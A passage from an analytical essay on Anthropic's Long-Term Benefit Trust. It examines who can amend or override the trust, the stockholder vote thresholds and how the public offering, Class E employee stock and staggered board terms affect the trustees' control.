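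Thirty days could easily run out before the trust had its majority, and copying the model would take much less time. The new majority could end the partnership or dismiss the people responsible, but it couldn't reliably take back a model that was already on the partner's servers. The trustees would have a much better chance of preventing the transfer if they had filled the seat before the notice arrived.

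## Who can change the trust or take away its powers

The trustees could lose their control of board seats if the rules that grant it change. Anthropic wrote those rules to allow changes, in some cases over the trustees' objections.

### Three ways to amend the arrangement

The rules are spread over the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all of these documents use the same procedures for amendments that could materially alter the trust or its rights. Three combinations of people could make such an amendment:

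- the trustees and the stockholders
- the trustees and the directors, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees

The time limit on the directors' role makes sense. While founders and investors chose most of the board, the directors' consent was a real check on the trustees. Without the limit, once the trust elects most directors, the trustees could pick people who would agree to give the trust more power, such as a veto over new models, without a stockholder vote.

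Morley and colleagues call the stockholder override "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. The company wanted to be able to repair the trust if it went wrong, because nobody had tried one like it before. The required supermajority grows over time because experience accumulates and because the company needs to be more firmly committed as its technology becomes more powerful.

This arrangement relies on the worst flaws showing up early. If a serious flaw appears only after the trust controls the board and the models are dangerous, stockholders will find it harder to fix than they would have in 2023.

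### The thresholds in the charter

Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave no figures for the override. They became public in 2024, when *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the relevant clause from a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware.

Stockholders could meet the threshold through separate votes in three groups or through one combined count. Both routes became harder a year after the trust's last board seat phased in. According to the post, that phase-in happened in November 2024.

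| Type of vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| One combined count of general votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Non-voting preferred stock didn't count in either method. The combined vote also excluded the Class T stock, so the trust couldn't vote against a change. Common stock held by anyone other than the founders, such as employees, counted only in the combined vote.

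Stockholders also needed approval from at least 75% of the board to amend the charter's provisions on Class T stock. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block an amendment. The trust could therefore protect itself from these amendments once it had elected two directors who would vote against them. On a board of seven, approval would take six votes, so two directors could still block an amendment.

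This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The failsafe is weak if stockholders need the approval of directors whom the trustees can replace. The post's writer thought Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

### Who could pass or block an override

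In this hypothetical example, the stockholders have 1,000 general votes: 200 for the seven co-founders, 100 for Series A investors, 500 for later investors and 200 for employees. The trustees have replaced several directors to stop the release of a profitable model, and the investors want to strip the trust of its powers.

Before November 2025, the investors could have won the separate votes with 101 founder votes, 51 Series A votes and 251 votes from later investors, or 403 in total. A minority of about 40% could therefore have overridden the trust even if everyone else had opposed it. Under the later thresholds, they need 150, 50 and 375 votes from the same groups, or 575 in total. The alternative combined count requires 850 votes, up from 750.

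Opponents of the override have to defeat both methods. If all the employees vote against it, the combined count can't exceed 800, so that method fails. But the employees don't take part in the separate votes, so the investors can still win those with the founders' help.

If two of the seven co-founders side with the trustees and all seven own equal amounts, the other five hold only 71% of the founders' stock, so the separate votes fail. But the two have only 57 votes, so the investors can still reach 850 if almost everyone else joins them. The trust survives if the employees side with the two co-founders. Later investors with 151 votes could also save it alone, because they would hold more than a quarter of their group's votes and more than 15% of the total.

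If the override takes the form of a charter amendment, the investors then have to persuade the board.

### Was the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared in 2024, before these thresholds were public. It argued that the trust might be powerless because its terms were unpublished, a stockholder majority of unknown size could override the trustees, and large investors might control enough votes to do so. Outsiders had no way to check whether the trust was in fact powerless.

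The concern about large investors has proved the weakest. Google and Amazon, the obvious candidates, hold stock with no general vote, and the charter's thresholds excluded non-voting preferred stock. However, Lichtenberg notes that Class N stock becomes Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so their shares could still give someone else votes. For now this makes little difference to the general vote, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of it. Once the co-founders' Class F share ends, a buyer could gain substantial voting power by acquiring these shares.

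The 2024 charter gave the trust some protection against a sudden change of control. Anthropic had to give it five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least 50% of the total voting power. The charter post favored a 2% trigger instead. Five days is very little time to find and elect a new director, and a buyer who built up a stake in small steps might never trigger the notice.

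More is now known about the size of the vote needed to override the trust, and 85% is a demanding threshold, but it is unclear which document contains the override. loops read the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026, found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement.

The 2024 charter post had given a similar reading of one clause, under which Anthropic could not disempower the holder of Class T stock while the stock existed. The post said this reading "seems crazy" and asked for a corporate law expert to look at the charter. Still, two readers, two years apart, concluded that the charter itself strongly protects the trust.

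An override in the trust agreement could be just as effective. Stockholders could use it to replace the trustees who control the Class T share, rewrite the trust's purpose or dissolve the trust, all without changing the share itself. If they replaced the trustees, the charter's protections for the trust would then protect the new trustees.

The trust has elected directors, though slowly, so "powerless" is too strong. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but the choice of Jay Kreps was not announced until May 2024. The charter post found nothing in the charter that explains the delay.

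### The unpublished agreements

The complaint about secrecy still applied as Anthropic prepared to go public. In early October 2026, loops urged the company to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, and on October 22 the Bilanz article described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

loops expected that the offering might bring the documents out. Companies that go public in the United States generally have to file their charter and their material contracts as exhibits to the registration statement, so that is the first place to look. It isn't clear whether either agreement is among Anthropic's exhibits.

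Morley and colleagues say that all the documents shared one set of procedures, which suggests that the charter's thresholds once applied in the trust agreement too. Only the agreement's text could confirm this or show whether Anthropic has changed the thresholds since. It would also show whether directors must approve an override, whether stockholders can remove a single trustee, and how much warning the trustees would get.

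The Voting Agreement would show whether the trust has promised to elect certain people as directors. It also defines "Founders," a term the old thresholds depended on. For example, if two co-founders left the company and no longer counted as founders, the remaining five would control the whole founders' vote.

### What the public offering changed

The old thresholds can't work as written after the offering because they relied on separate votes of preferred stockholders, and Anthropic's stock now consists of five classes of common stock.

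If a combined count included the Class F share, its 50.1% of the general vote would also let a majority of the co-founders block an override, whether the threshold was 75% or 85%. An outside investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not pass an override if most of the co-founders voted no.

Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees and the stockholders can amend the arrangement together, but did not say how large a stockholder vote this takes. If an ordinary majority is enough, four co-founders could supply it with the same 50.1%, and they and the trustees could rewrite the trust's terms even if every other stockholder objected.

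Anthropic also created Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. The stock has no economic rights and carries a vote "only on certain limited matters." The filing's cover doesn't list these matters and refers readers to its description of capital stock. One of them is presumably the choice of the designated director.

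Mowshowitz went much further, concluding from the original filing that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This conclusion can be read in two ways.

On a narrow reading, the co-founders and employees can only keep the trust's candidate out of the designated seat. The co-founders would need the nominating committee to refuse the candidate first. The trust would keep its other three directors and could propose someone else for the seat.

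On a broad reading, the Class F and Class E votes together can amend the trust or take away its powers. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which would fit a rule requiring consent from both the co-founders and the employees. Such a rule would also explain why Anthropic created a class of stock for employees, which seems elaborate if its only purpose is to fill one board seat. Mowshowitz's wording suggests the broad reading, but confirming it would require the exact rule on Class E votes, including what share of the employees must agree.

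In 2023 the failsafe belonged to stockholders, and its stated purpose was to protect their interests. If the broad reading is right, it now belongs to the company's leaders and employees, and public investors have no part in it beyond whatever the Class A vote allows.

Employees might be better judges than investors in some disputes. If the trustees stopped a release because of a worrying test result, for example, some employees would have run the test and many others could follow an argument about it. But their jobs, and for many of them their savings, depend on the company doing well. Managers also decide whom to hire and dismiss, so over time they shape the group that would vote. The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 showed that employees don't always side with the body that is supposed to restrain the company.

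### If the Class T share disappears or changes hands

Anthropic's registration statement also allows for the trust losing its share. The company says it planned for this to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," according to the Reuters article carried by KSL. If the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

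This fallback is fairly weak. The directors would keep their legal duty to balance the three interests, but Anthropic created the trust because that duty is so hard to enforce. If a sovereign wealth fund acquired the share and wanted Anthropic to release models faster, it could elect four directors who agreed (subject to the extra approval for one seat). Those directors would have to inform themselves and weigh the public benefit before each release, but they could still approve nearly every release, and only stockholders could sue.

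The charter reserves the stock for the trust, so a sale is not the most likely way for this to happen. Amending the trust agreement to remove the mission from the trust's purpose could have much the same effect, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its name and its stock.

If the Class T stock ceased to exist, someone else would have to elect the four directors. The natural choice would be the stockholders who already elect the other three. The co-founders would then choose the entire board for as long as the Class F share lasts.

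After the Class F share ends, the Class A holders would take over. They could not replace the whole board at once, because Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size. According to Reuters, companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers. A buyer with a majority of the votes would normally need two annual elections to win most of the seats. This gives the directors time to resist a buyer who cares only about profit, but it would equally protect directors who had lost interest in the mission.

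### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." An override limits the harm that bad trustees could do. Without one, a group with poor judgment could keep appointing similar people for decades, because the trustees choose their own successors. Courts would rarely step in, and the public can't vote the trustees out. Investors might also have been unwilling to put billions of dollars into a company that a handful of people could ruin with no remedy.

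Frazier also pointed out that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. An override held by the founders would do little to address that doubt, because the founders would have no reason to use it against trustees who were too close to them.

An override held by people with money in the company, like their right to sue the trustees, protects well against trustees who are too strict but poorly against those who are too lax.

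Stockholders' power to change the trust can influence trustees even if it is never used. A trustee who expects to lose a vote might accept a risky release to preserve the trust for a more important dispute, and could reason the same way about every release. A high threshold reduces this pressure, since 85% of a varied group of stockholders will rarely agree on anything controversial.

The stockholders might agree if nearly all of them stood to lose a lot of money. That could happen because the trustees had become reckless or foolish and were wrecking a useful company, or because they had correctly stopped a very profitable and very dangerous model. The votes could look the same in both cases, so no required percentage of votes can distinguish between them.

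In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety precautions last even when it conflicted sharply with profit. Anthropic's approach in 2023 was to make the commitment harder to undo each time the trust gained power, but never impossible.

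Delaying an override might help where requiring a higher percentage of the vote can't. Suppose an override took effect only six months after the vote, and the trustees could publish their reasons in the meantime. If they had stopped a dangerous model, governments would have time to look at the evidence and some stockholders might change their minds. The drawback is that trustees who really were wrecking the company would stay in control for those six months.
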